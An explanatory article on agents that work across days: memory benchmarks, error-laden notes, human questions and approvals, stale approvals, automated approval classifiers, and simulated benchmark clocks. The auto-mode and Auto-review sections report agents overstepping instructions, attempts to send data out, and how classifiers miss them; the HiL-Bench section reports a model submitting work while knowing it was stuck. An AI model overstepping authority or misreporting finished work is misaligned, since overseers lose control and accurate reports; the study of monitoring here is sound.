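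These are an engineer's observations of a few runs, with no controlled comparison of old and new models across many tasks. They support Anthropic's general point that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do, and that the assumption may stop being true. They don't show that stronger models can do without notes. Resets fixed a habit that appeared during continuous work, but the invoice agent starts afresh on Thursday because two days have passed. Claude Opus 4.6 needed neither resets nor sprints, yet it left out half a rule per summary on average in Salle and colleagues' tests. In Anthropic's builds, the agent could reread the specification because it was in a file.

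### Thirty workdays with and without memory

A developer can also install a separate memory system, which extracts facts from an agent's sessions and supplies them later. Several companies sell these. In their study for Apple, Jung and colleagues tested whether these systems help, using a benchmark called MetaClaw. It has 346 rounds of work over 30 simulated workdays, and some rounds depend on procedures from earlier days. A new session starts each workday, so the agent has to carry over what it learned.

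Jung and colleagues ran ten models in ten configurations of harness and memory. Claude Code and the open-source agent Hermes each ran with no memory, with the harness's built-in memory (native memory), and with native memory plus an added memory system. Codex ran only with its native memory. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models, calculated from their reported results.

| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes | Codex |
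|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 50% | not tested |
| Native | 61% | 65% | 57% |
| Native and Mem0 | 67% | 67% | not tested |
| Native and Hindsight | 66% | 64% | not tested |
| Native and GBrain | 67% | not tested | not tested |

In Claude Code and Hermes, every model did better with any of these memories than with none. But adding another memory system to native memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, 8 of them with Hermes. Only four of these drops exceeded 5 points, and some may be due to chance, since each combination ran once. Still, a company that already uses Hermes's native memory couldn't count on a gain from adding a second system. With Mem0 added, GPT-5.4's score rose from 54% to 69%, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's fell from 71% to 63%.

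Even the agents without memory could search the transcripts of earlier sessions, but most of them seldom did. Gemini-3.7F used 7.6% of its tool calls for such searches, while no other model used more than 1.6%, and it was the only model to search in all ten configurations. It also had the best scores without memory, at 64% in Claude Code and 73% in Hermes, compared with 52% and 59% for the next best model. The searches may have raised its scores, since Jung and colleagues found that they recovered procedures from earlier days. But Gemini-3.7F may also simply be better at these tasks, and only a run without the search tool could separate the two explanations.

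A second test shows how much an agent's answers depend on which facts its memory stores. LongMemEval is a set of questions about long conversation histories, which models normally receive in a single prompt. Jung and colleagues spread each history over consecutive simulated days, stopped the agent between sessions and asked the question in the last one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code's native memory scored 91 and Hermes's scored 51. Hermes limits the size of its memory and rejects new facts once it is full, so most of the facts were never stored. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised Hermes's score to 74.

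On MetaClaw, however, adding Hindsight to Hermes lowered the same model's score from 74% to 69%. A large store of facts helps an agent answer questions about old details, but it may do little for one that mainly follows a few procedures. The invoice task needs only three or four facts, so a developer would gain more from making sure the agent has the right ones when it resumes on Thursday than from installing a larger memory.

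### How a wrong note survives

A note can also be wrong, and an agent that starts with an empty context is less likely to notice. Suppose the agent guessed on Monday that a customer's time zone follows from the billing address, and said so in a comment that nobody answered. By Thursday the note may read "time zone comes from the billing address", as if someone had confirmed it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines the stored memories of two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, for this kind of error. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information. The memories also tended to omit the conditions under which a statement held.

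An agent's notes can list a completed step as still open. If the agent writes "next: ask the manager for approval" and sends the request a minute later without updating the note, the next run may ask again. Recording a step as done when it isn't is usually worse, because an agent that finds "tested on old invoices" in its notes is likely to skip the test. Both mistakes leave evidence outside the notes, such as the request itself or a missing test result. But if a prohibition is lost from the notes, nothing in the files or the issue's status shows that it existed, so prohibitions are the most important thing to copy word for word.

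An agent may not correct a mistake in its memory as it works, even when it sees evidence against it. *KEEPER* (2026) traces one run in which an agent's memory placed it in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room, but the mistake about the pot survived several more updates, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. Later the room in memory was wrong again.

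*MemDoctor* (2026) measures how memory errors affect an agent by inserting them into its memory of 20 conversations. At the end, 80% of the distorted facts were still there, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record as evidence. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in the memory or the saved images supported the right answer, and by 10 points when something did. Keeping the transcript alongside the notes is therefore useful even if the agent seldom reads it.

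A wrong rule in an agent's notes can also shape its next piece of work, from which the agent then derives the same rule again, as *More Memory, Worse Agents (2026)* describes. If the invoice agent takes every time zone from the billing address, its own finished invoices will later look like proof that the company does it this way. The paper proposes storing only the records of past work, deriving lessons from them when a task needs them, and discarding those lessons afterwards. This fits Liu's finding that notes improve when their writer can read the full record.

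When a saved note is suspect, a person or a system has to find the correct information and save it in the note's place, rather than just delete the note. *StateWise (2026)* compares 150 cases with a correct, a wrong and a missing memory record. The main score for task completion was 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with none. Having no record was only modestly better than having a wrong one, because the agent still lacked information it needed.

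Anthropic began offering one way to do this in May 2026, as a research preview in Managed Agents. A scheduled process, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for recurring mistakes and revises the notes. Users can let it make changes automatically or check them first. A review between Tuesday and Thursday could find that the rule about billing addresses came from a comment nobody answered and mark it as a guess, but only the developer could say whether the rule was right.

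## Pausing for human replies and approvals

The invoice agent stops twice, once for a developer's answer and once for a manager's approval. Both times, the session goes idle until a person's reply starts the next run. The two pauses need different rules, especially for when nobody replies, so a single "wait for a human" feature doesn't suit both.

### Questions, approvals and reviews

An agent asks a question when it lacks information, such as which time zone to use, and anyone who knows the answer can reply. It requests approval when it lacks authority. For example, if a company lets only the manager decide on releases, the agent needs the manager's approval even if it is certain that its fix is right. A developer can't give that approval, even one who knows the code much better than the manager. In a review, someone judges the work itself and often sends back corrections.

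| | Question | Approval | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Information | Authority | A second judgement of the work |
| Who can respond | Anyone who knows | Only someone entitled to decide | Someone able to assess the work |
| In the invoice task | "Which time zone?" | "May I release this?" | "Is this fix correct?" |
| Usual reply | A fact or a choice | Yes or no | Acceptance or corrections |

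People can review an agent's work before it is finished. For example, GitHub lets users ask its agent for a plan, or for changes on a branch, before the agent opens a pull request. A developer can then reject an approach before the agent has spent much time on it.

A single message can mix these kinds. An agent that writes "I used the customer's time zone. May I release the fix?" is requesting approval, but it is also implicitly asking whether the time zone was right. If the manager says yes, the agent can't tell whether the manager agrees about the time zone or didn't notice it. Separate requests avoid this confusion and can go to different people.

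### From a tool call to a stored request

A harness can let the model ask for help through a tool, just as it lets the model run a command. The difference is that a command returns in seconds or minutes, while the developer answers after 17 hours and 40 minutes. No process should stay open for that long, and GitHub's 59-minute limit on sessions would prevent it anyway. The harness therefore saves the call as an unfinished request and ends the run. For Monday's question, the saved request might look like this:

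| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | 41 |
| Tool call it belongs to | Call 27 in the invoice session |
| Kind | Question |
| Text | Should invoices use the customer's time zone or the company's? |
| Posted as | Comment 812 |
| Who may answer | Anyone in the billing team |
| If nobody answers by Tuesday 12:00 | Send a reminder |
| Status | Open |

The question also has to reach someone. Anthropic lists an inbox and an outbox among the five basic parts of an always-on agent. If the harness saves the request and the outgoing message in a single step, a crash can't leave the agent waiting for an answer to a question that nobody received.

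The developer's reply arrives as an ordinary event, and the harness has to work out which request it answers. This is easy if the developer replies directly under comment 812 or presses a button linked to request 41. The harness checks that this person is allowed to answer, changes the request's status from open to answered, and adds the reply to the session log as the result of call 27. It then calls the model, which continues as if the tool call had taken all night. The result should include the times of the question and the answer, because otherwise the model may not account for the fact that it is now Tuesday.

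Matching a reply to its question is harder when someone just writes "the customer's" in a busy chat channel. A model can usually guess which question the reply answers, and that may be good enough for ordinary questions. Guessing is too risky for approvals, because "yes, go ahead" could refer to something else. Approvals should require a button click or an explicit reference to the request.

Some replies don't resolve the request. If the developer writes "ask Maria, she knows", the request should stay open, now addressed to Maria. If the agent should keep working while it waits, the harness can immediately return "question posted, no answer yet" as the tool's result and deliver the real answer later as a new message.

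### When nobody answers

Suppose the developer is on holiday on Tuesday. The harness or the agent can follow several policies:

| Policy | What the invoice agent would do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay blocked | Wait until someone answers | The task may never finish |
| Do other work | Write the tests that don't depend on the time zone | Such work may soon run out |
| Proceed on a reversible assumption | Use the customer's time zone and flag this at the top of the pull request | The reader may overlook the flag |
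| Escalate | Ask a second developer | More people lose time |
| Expire | Close the task and report what is missing | The work so far may be wasted |

These policies combine well. The agent could do other work on Monday, send a reminder on Tuesday, ask someone else on Wednesday and give up a week later.

The agent can sensibly proceed on an assumption about the time zone, because the choice affects a few lines of code that it was already allowed to edit and that someone can still change before the release. But if the agent is about to delete an old customer database and asks which of two databases is the old one, it should stay blocked or escalate, because a wrong guess can't be undone. The decision depends on whether someone can easily reverse the result and will find out in time that they need to.

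An agent may act on its best guess when a question goes unanswered, within the limits it already had, but an unanswered approval request means nobody has made the decision. The manager may be on a plane, may not have received the notification, or may have read the request, felt uneasy and put off answering, in which case silence is closer to a no. If the harness treated silence as a yes, it would approve every release requested while the mail server was down. It would also approve releases most often at night and during holidays, when the fewest people are around to deal with a bad one.

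Some organisations agree in advance that a small change goes ahead if nobody objects within a day or two, and this works well for them. The permission comes from whoever made the rule, which covers a known type of change and a known waiting period. An agent can follow such a rule, but it shouldn't invent one because a manager is slow to reply. If no rule applies, the request should go to someone else with the same authority, or expire.

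A harness for human approvals should record three outcomes: yes, no and no answer. Codex, which can send approval requests to a second model instead of a person, treats a timeout differently from a denial, according to OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*. After a denial, the main agent must find a safer method or ask the user. After a timeout, it is told that the lack of a decision doesn't prove the action unsafe. An agent can reasonably send a reminder if nobody answers, but it shouldn't send the same request again after a no.

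### When a question is worth the wait

An agent that can guess has to weigh the risk of guessing wrong against the cost of waiting. If p is the chance that the guess is wrong, R the rework a wrong guess would cause and W the cost of waiting for an answer, it should ask and wait when

pR > W

If a guess has a 20% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess means six hours of rework, guessing loses 1.2 hours on average. The agent should ask if it has other work to do and would lose only half an hour by waiting, but go ahead if it would sit idle overnight and lose 14 hours. When waiting loses half an hour, asking saves time on average if the chance of a mistake is above about 8%. Asking never saves time when waiting loses 14 hours, because even a wrong guess loses only six.

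The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. If a is the agent's choice, y the answer it might receive and U how good the outcome is, the value of asking is

VoI = E<sub>y</sub>[max<sub>a</sub> E(U | a, y)] − max<sub>a</sub> E(U | a)

The first term is the agent's expected result if it hears the answer before choosing, and the second is the expected result of its best choice without the answer. In the example, guessing loses 1.2 hours on average and a perfect answer prevents that loss, so the answer is worth 1.2 hours.

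Two recent systems apply this idea to language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that continually estimates what the user wants and asks a question only when the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. An older approach picks the question that reduces uncertainty most, but the answer may make no difference to the task.

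The length of a wait is a poor measure of the harm it does. The invoice agent waited 17 hours and 40 minutes for an answer but lost very little. Even if it had guessed the time zone on Monday evening and finished the fix, it couldn't have requested approval until the developer confirmed it on Tuesday at 10:00. A correct guess would have saved the 15 minutes of the second run, and a wrong one would have saved nothing. During an outage, however, a one-hour wait might do serious harm.

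An agent can also ask a question without waiting for the answer. In the case where waiting would mean a 14-hour delay, the agent should still post its question before it carries on. If its guess is wrong, the developer can then correct it in the morning, perhaps before the agent has done all six hours of work and certainly before the release. Guessing silently saves no time and leaves someone else to discover the mistake.

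According to *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), questions also interrupt users, cause delays, and reduce users' trust in an agent that asks too much. They may annoy coworkers too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that people at the company really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT messages them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent's question to its own user is probably less irritating, so the invoice agent might do well to send its question through the person who assigned the issue.

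The rule is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of p, the chance of a mistake, and an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its instructions will put p near zero.

### Do agents ask when instructions are incomplete?

In an early test, *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave agents 500 real programming issues in three versions: the full text, a summary with details missing, and the same summary with a simulated user who knew the full text. Models didn't ask the simulated user anything unless they were explicitly prompted to interact.

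By 2026, models varied widely in how often they asked users for missing information. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks in three benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On 100 code repair tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. With the tool, GPT-5.2 solved 91% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts, up from 69%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from its few questions, but it solved 79% without them. On tasks that required many different tools, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts but gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most common fault in the models' questions was combining several into one.

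Agents adjust how often they ask questions to what they know about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting with it, waiting for questions, or that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. The answers raised its progress score by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive, so the executive condition gave about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. A harness could tell the model when the developer is likely to reply, so that it can adjust how often it asks.

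In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to find. They hid three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half programming. Some details were missing, and some instructions were ambiguous or contradicted each other. A simulated colleague revealed a hidden detail only if the agent asked about it. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

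| Model | Queries, complete information | Queries, had to ask | Programming, complete information | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These results understate how well the models asked questions, because an agent passed only if it uncovered every hidden detail. One that found three out of four scored the same as one that never asked. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the details, while the GPT models uncovered less than a quarter, mostly because they didn't notice that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to alignment, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but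 submitted its work anyway.

Models can be trained to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded an open model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that uncovered a hidden detail and penalized it slightly for irrelevant or repeated ones. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks it hadn't seen before. Training on database queries also helped it with programming.

Newer models still leave many questions unasked. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent interviewed a simulated client, decided when to stop, and then wrote the software alone. Its prompt told it to ask about missing details, so the test measures how well agents ask more than whether they think of asking. GPT-6 Astra did best, producing working software for 67% of the tasks. Across the nine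 models tested, the interviews fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average.

Li and colleagues varied the conditions for two of the cheaper models. The figures are the share of tasks in which the software passed every test:

| Model | No questions | Questions while coding | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
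| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

Surprisingly, agents did much worse when they could ask at any time. Li and colleagues suggest that answers arriving in the middle of the work get mixed up with the agent's earlier assumptions. Trinh and colleagues found that agents discover most gaps by working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, it uncovered 11% of the hidden details, compared with 61% when it could explore. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues' agents could inspect the client's files before they asked anything. Both are consistent with an agent exploring first, then asking, and only then starting to build. That order also suits an agent whose developer goes home at 17:00, because it asks its questions while someone is still there to answer them.

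The simulated person answers at once in all of these tests, so none of them shows whether an agent would weigh a question against a night's delay. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by measuring how the timing of an answer affects success. The researchers withheld one detail from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work, much as if a reply had arrived while the agent carried on. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned the goal after 10% of the work, 50% of the time after 30%, and 39% after 70%, which was no better than never learning it (40%). On code repair tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without it.

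Each of these figures comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model. They suggest that carrying on while waiting for a reply is reasonable for code, which an agent can revise, but a poor idea when the agent doesn't know what the user wants. In 300 further sessions where agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 had done 43% of its work when it asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done 50%.

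Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask can reduce the burden on users with only a modest loss in task performance. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions per task in simulated customer service and shopping. After that, the harness refused further questions and the agent went ahead without asking. The paper counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. The limits reduced this burden by 36% to 73%, and agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions.

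Zhang and colleagues count a question as valuable only if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. The invoice agent's question would fail this test if the company's help pages already stated which time zone invoices use. A limit on questions must not apply to approval requests, though, because an agent that can't ask a question can still guess the answer, but it has no authority to act without approval.

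### Approvals that go stale

Suppose the invoice fix also needs a time zone column in the customer table. On Tuesday the agent asks the manager to approve a script that adds it. On Wednesday a colleague tidies up the same branch and edits the script so that it also deletes an old column, which the invoice archive still uses. On Thursday the manager reads Tuesday's message, which mentions only the new column, and approves it. If the agent now runs whatever script is on the branch, it will delete data without approval.

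An approval can go stale even if the script stays the same, because the manager approved a change to the database as it was on Tuesday. If another team added a column with the same name on Wednesday, the script might fail halfway or overwrite their data.

The remedy is to attach the approval to the exact content and give it an expiry time. A harness can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file at all:

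1. On Tuesday the harness saves a copy of the script and records its hash, along with the current version of the database schema.
2. It shows the manager that saved copy and not only the agent's description of it.
3. When the manager approves, it records who approved which hash, and until when the approval is valid.
4. Just before the release, it checks that the script and the schema still match the record, and that the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it.
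5. If everything matches, it marks the approval as used and runs the saved copy. Otherwise it sends a new request that shows what has changed.

The harness should make these checks itself, because a model might treat a small difference as unimportant. The request and the approval have separate time limits. The request might stay open for a week because managers are busy, but the approval might be valid for only an hour after the manager gives it. If the release system is down on Thursday evening, the agent can't use Thursday's approval on Monday.

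In Codex, a user can override the automated reviewer's denial of an action, but the override covers only that exact action and allows one retry in the same context. OpenClaw reloads the list of pending approvals when a user reopens a chat, so the user doesn't see requests that are no longer open.

With strict matching, even correcting a typo in the script changes the hash and sends the manager another request. People who receive many near-identical requests may stop reading them, so the agent should finish its edits before requesting approval, and a repeat request should show only what changed.

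### Approval when no person is present

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or edited a file. An agent that started at 22:00 could stop at 22:03 and wait until morning. Users could switch the prompts off, but then nothing checked what the agent did. Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a third option, in which a second model decides whether to approve each request. In August 2026 Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

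Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of agent actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review and reverse them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that judges whether the user has authorised the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first flagged.

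In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. The system missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

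In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the code's history. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier. This is the same stale approval problem, but here a model has to interpret whether a loosely worded sentence covers a particular command, which is harder than comparing two hashes. Anthropic reports that it hasn't found a change to the classifier's prompt that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

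When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for approval. If it is running without an interface, nobody can give approval, so it ends the process instead of waiting.

In OpenAI's version, Codex can act inside its sandbox without approval, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer method, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

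An approval rate of 99% is weak evidence of safety, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, and it denied 90.3% of them. They warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security. OpenAI's figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because each company wrote its own tests and distinguishes routine from risky actions differently.

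It may be more useful to compare these systems with the people they replace. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. In an experiment it describes, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Developers on a real project might do better, since the testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. These objections probably don't reverse the result for routine prompts, because the gap is so large.

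Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

However, an automated reviewer has no authority of its own to give. OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Anthropic's default rules block a production release unless the user has authorised it, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If the invoice agent were working at 02:00, an automated reviewer could let it download a testing tool, but the release would have to wait for the manager.

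## How environments fast-forward simulated time

Testing how an agent handles an answer that takes all night to arrive would normally take all night, and a benchmark or training run may need thousands of attempts. Environments for such tasks therefore have a simulated clock that can skip the waiting, though it is hard to make sure that the clock skips nothing else.

### Jumping to the next event

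Discrete-event simulation is the standard way to skip empty time. The program keeps a queue of future events, sorted by time. It moves the clock straight to the earliest event and processes that event, which may add new events to the queue. Then it moves the clock to the next event.

After the invoice agent asks its question on Monday at 16:20, the queue might hold the developer's answer (Tuesday 10:00) and a colleague's edit to the invoice code (Wednesday 11:00). The clock then moves to Tuesday 10:00 in one step. The manager's approval enters the queue only after the agent requests it.

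*LoRa and LoRaWAN simulator-cum-emulator with CAD and capture effect in Python* (2026) describes a simulator of this kind for low-power radio devices, which sleep most of the time. Each task adds one to a counter when it wakes and subtracts one when it pauses, and the clock can move only when the counter is zero. A task that should take time must call a function that puts it to sleep for a simulated duration.

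Harnesses and command-line tools, however, are ordinary programs that take real time and don't report to a scheduler. Suppose a simple simulator delivers the issue at 16:00 on Monday and immediately jumps to the next event, the developer's answer on Tuesday. The agent has only just opened the first file, so the answer arrives before the agent has asked the question. If the agent was running a test with a 30-minute limit, the test fails because 18 hours have passed on the simulated clock.

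A counter like the radio simulator's would prevent the jump, but the clock would stop while the agent worked, so 20 minutes of work would take no simulated time. The designer of an agent environment also has to decide how much simulated time the agent's work should take.

### How much time should work take?

One way is to run the simulated clock at a constant multiple of real time. At 100 simulated seconds per real second, 72 hours pass in about 43 minutes. However, the agent's first run still takes 20 real minutes, so it would ask its question at 01:20 on Wednesday, over 15 hours after the developer was supposed to answer it.

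OfficeTown, the office simulation by Wei and colleagues, reduces this problem by varying the speed of its clock. The clock runs at up to 120 simulated seconds per real second, and slows down or pauses as unfinished work piles up. In one run, an office of twelve professionals, all played by GPT-5.5, worked through 181 simulated days, which would take about 36 hours at top speed. A variable speed suits an office where somebody is nearly always busy, because a clock that jumps ahead only when everyone is idle would rarely do so. However, the same piece of work can take more or less simulated time depending on how busy the rest of the office is.

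A designer can also make each action take a fixed amount of simulated time. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six model-run firms trade coffee for 90 simulated days. Each trading command takes 30 simulated minutes, even if it only displays a list. The working day lasts from 09:00 to 19:00, so an agent can issue at most 20 commands a day. An agent with nothing left to do can skip to the next morning without penalty, and an idle agent wakes the same day if an offer or message arrives.

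*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) advances the simulated clock by an amount that depends on the action, from 10 minutes for checking a bank balance to 60 for opening a shop. A message takes 30 minutes whether it goes to one supplier or to ten, so an agent that writes to suppliers one at a time can spend a whole day on twenty messages.

Giving each action a fixed duration in simulated time makes results independent of the speed of the provider's computers. But the clock doesn't advance during anything the designer didn't assign a duration to. In CoffeeBench, thinking takes no simulated time, and neither do commands in the agent's own shell that don't touch the market. This is reasonable for a trader, whose important decisions all go through the market. But the invoice agent does nearly all its work in a shell, so under the same rule its clock would hardly move.

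Other clocks move only when the agent chooses to wait. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents forecast real events, the `next_day` command moves the date forward and reveals that day's news and any questions it has settled. ReLiveGym also has this kind of clock. The design is simple and suits daily forecasts, but it makes interruptions impossible. The accountant's comment couldn't arrive at 10:05 while the agent was working on the fix, because the clock wouldn't reach 10:05 until the agent chose to wait.

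Gaia2, the benchmark by Froger and colleagues, runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), Meta's platform for building simulated worlds. ARE's event loop runs separately from the agent, so the simulated clock keeps moving in real time while the model is thinking. If the agent calls a wait tool, either for a set period or until the next notification, the clock jumps from event to event instead. According to *ARE* (2025), scenarios that would take hours can then run in minutes. ARE can also be set to advance in fixed steps, of one second by default, according to Meta's *Environment API*.

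In Gaia2, the clock skips idle time only if the agent calls the tool. SCLATE, which Jung and colleagues built at Apple, has a hybrid clock that follows real time while the agent or a tool is working and jumps ahead automatically when everything is idle.

The table shows how each clock would handle the invoice agent's first run, which starts at 16:00 on Monday and takes 20 real minutes. The second row assumes CoffeeBench's working hours and 12 commands that advance simulated time.

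| Clock | Time shown when the run ends | How the following night passes | Can an event arrive during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 100 | Wednesday 01:20 | At the same constant speed | Yes |
| 30 minutes per command | Tuesday 12:00 | The agent skips to the morning | Yes, between commands |
| Moves only when the agent waits | Monday 16:00 | The agent waits | No |
| Real time with a wait tool | Monday 16:20 | The agent calls the tool | Yes |
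| Hybrid | Monday 16:20 | The clock jumps by itself | Yes |

### Events and deadlines in Gaia2

Gaia2 simulates a phone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. People wrote 800 scenarios for it, and Froger and colleagues added 320 variations with random faults or with other agents in place of the apps.

The events of a scenario form a graph. An arrow from one event to another means the second can't happen until the first has, and the arrow may also set a delay between them. In one scenario, the agent emails four people an invitation to a film night and then tells the user which day it chose. That report starts four timers, and the replies arrive 107, 159, 189 and 200 seconds later. An event can also depend on a condition. For example, a cab company can cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one.

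The graph includes the changes that a correct solution has to make, such as sending a certain email. A verifier program compares these changes with what the agent did. It ignores how the agent looked for information, so agents can explore freely. The verifier's results matched human judgments on 98% of 450 runs.

An agent doesn't necessarily hear about every event. Gaia2 has three notification levels:

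- At the low level, the agent receives only messages from the user.
- At the medium level, which is the default, it also receives new emails and chat messages, changes that other people make to calendar events, and news about orders and cabs.
- At the high level, it is told about everything, including new products in a shop.

At any level, the agent can open an app and look. Researchers can therefore use the same scenario to test both an agent that reacts to notifications and one that has to check for itself. Maldaner and colleagues note that Gaia2 has a clear notification queue, whereas agents in their SentinelBench have to monitor messy web pages.

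One group of 160 scenarios tests timing. In a typical task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, and orders one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Froger and colleagues limited the scenarios to five minutes to make them easier to write and score. The agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The model's thinking time matters a great deal in a 30-second window. Froger and colleagues ran these scenarios in the normal mode, where generating text takes simulated time, and in an "instant" mode, where it takes none. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting passed 0% of the scenarios in normal mode and 34.4% in instant mode, while Claude 4 Sonnet passed 8.1% and 26.7%. In normal mode, GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned, passing 5.2% at the minimal setting and 2.3% at the low one.

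Slow thinking was therefore a large part of the problem for these 2025 models, but both still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when thinking took no time. The simple harness probably did not cause these failures, because letting three of the models call several tools at once changed their timing scores by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### SCLATE's scheduling loop

In Gaia2, only the scenario can put events on the schedule. If a harness has a nightly job of its own, such as tidying the agent's memory, Gaia2's clock takes no account of it. SCLATE lets both the benchmark and the agent add events. Its scheduler repeats these steps:

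1. It records the current situation, including the simulated time, the state of the apps, the agent's latest actions and the events that have already happened.
2. It asks each source of events for its next event. A source may have nothing to offer yet. In the invoice task, the source for the developer's answer would stay silent until the agent had posted its question.
3. It checks whether anything is busy. If the agent is in the middle of a turn, or a background job is holding the clock, the clock advances by the real time that has passed, and only events that are now due can happen. If nothing is busy, the clock jumps to the earliest event on offer. If there are no events left, the run ends.
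4. It carries out the chosen event, for instance by delivering a message, changing an app, or stopping the agent and saving its state. It then marks the event as done, so that events that depend on it can follow, and starts again.

Applied to the invoice task, the loop would work like this:

| Simulated time | What the scheduler does | Real time used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | Delivers the issue | 0 min |
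| Monday 16:00–16:20 | Follows real time while the agent works | 20 min |
| Monday 16:20 to Tuesday 10:00 | Jumps, then delivers the answer | 20 min |
| Tuesday 10:00–10:15 | Follows real time | 35 min |
| Tuesday 10:15 to Thursday 15:55 | Jumps, then delivers the approval | 35 min |
| Thursday 15:55–16:00 | Follows real time | 40 min |

If the agent sets itself a reminder for Wednesday, the scheduler must account for it to avoid fast-forwarding past it. SCLATE therefore reads the harness's list of timers and calculates when each one is due.

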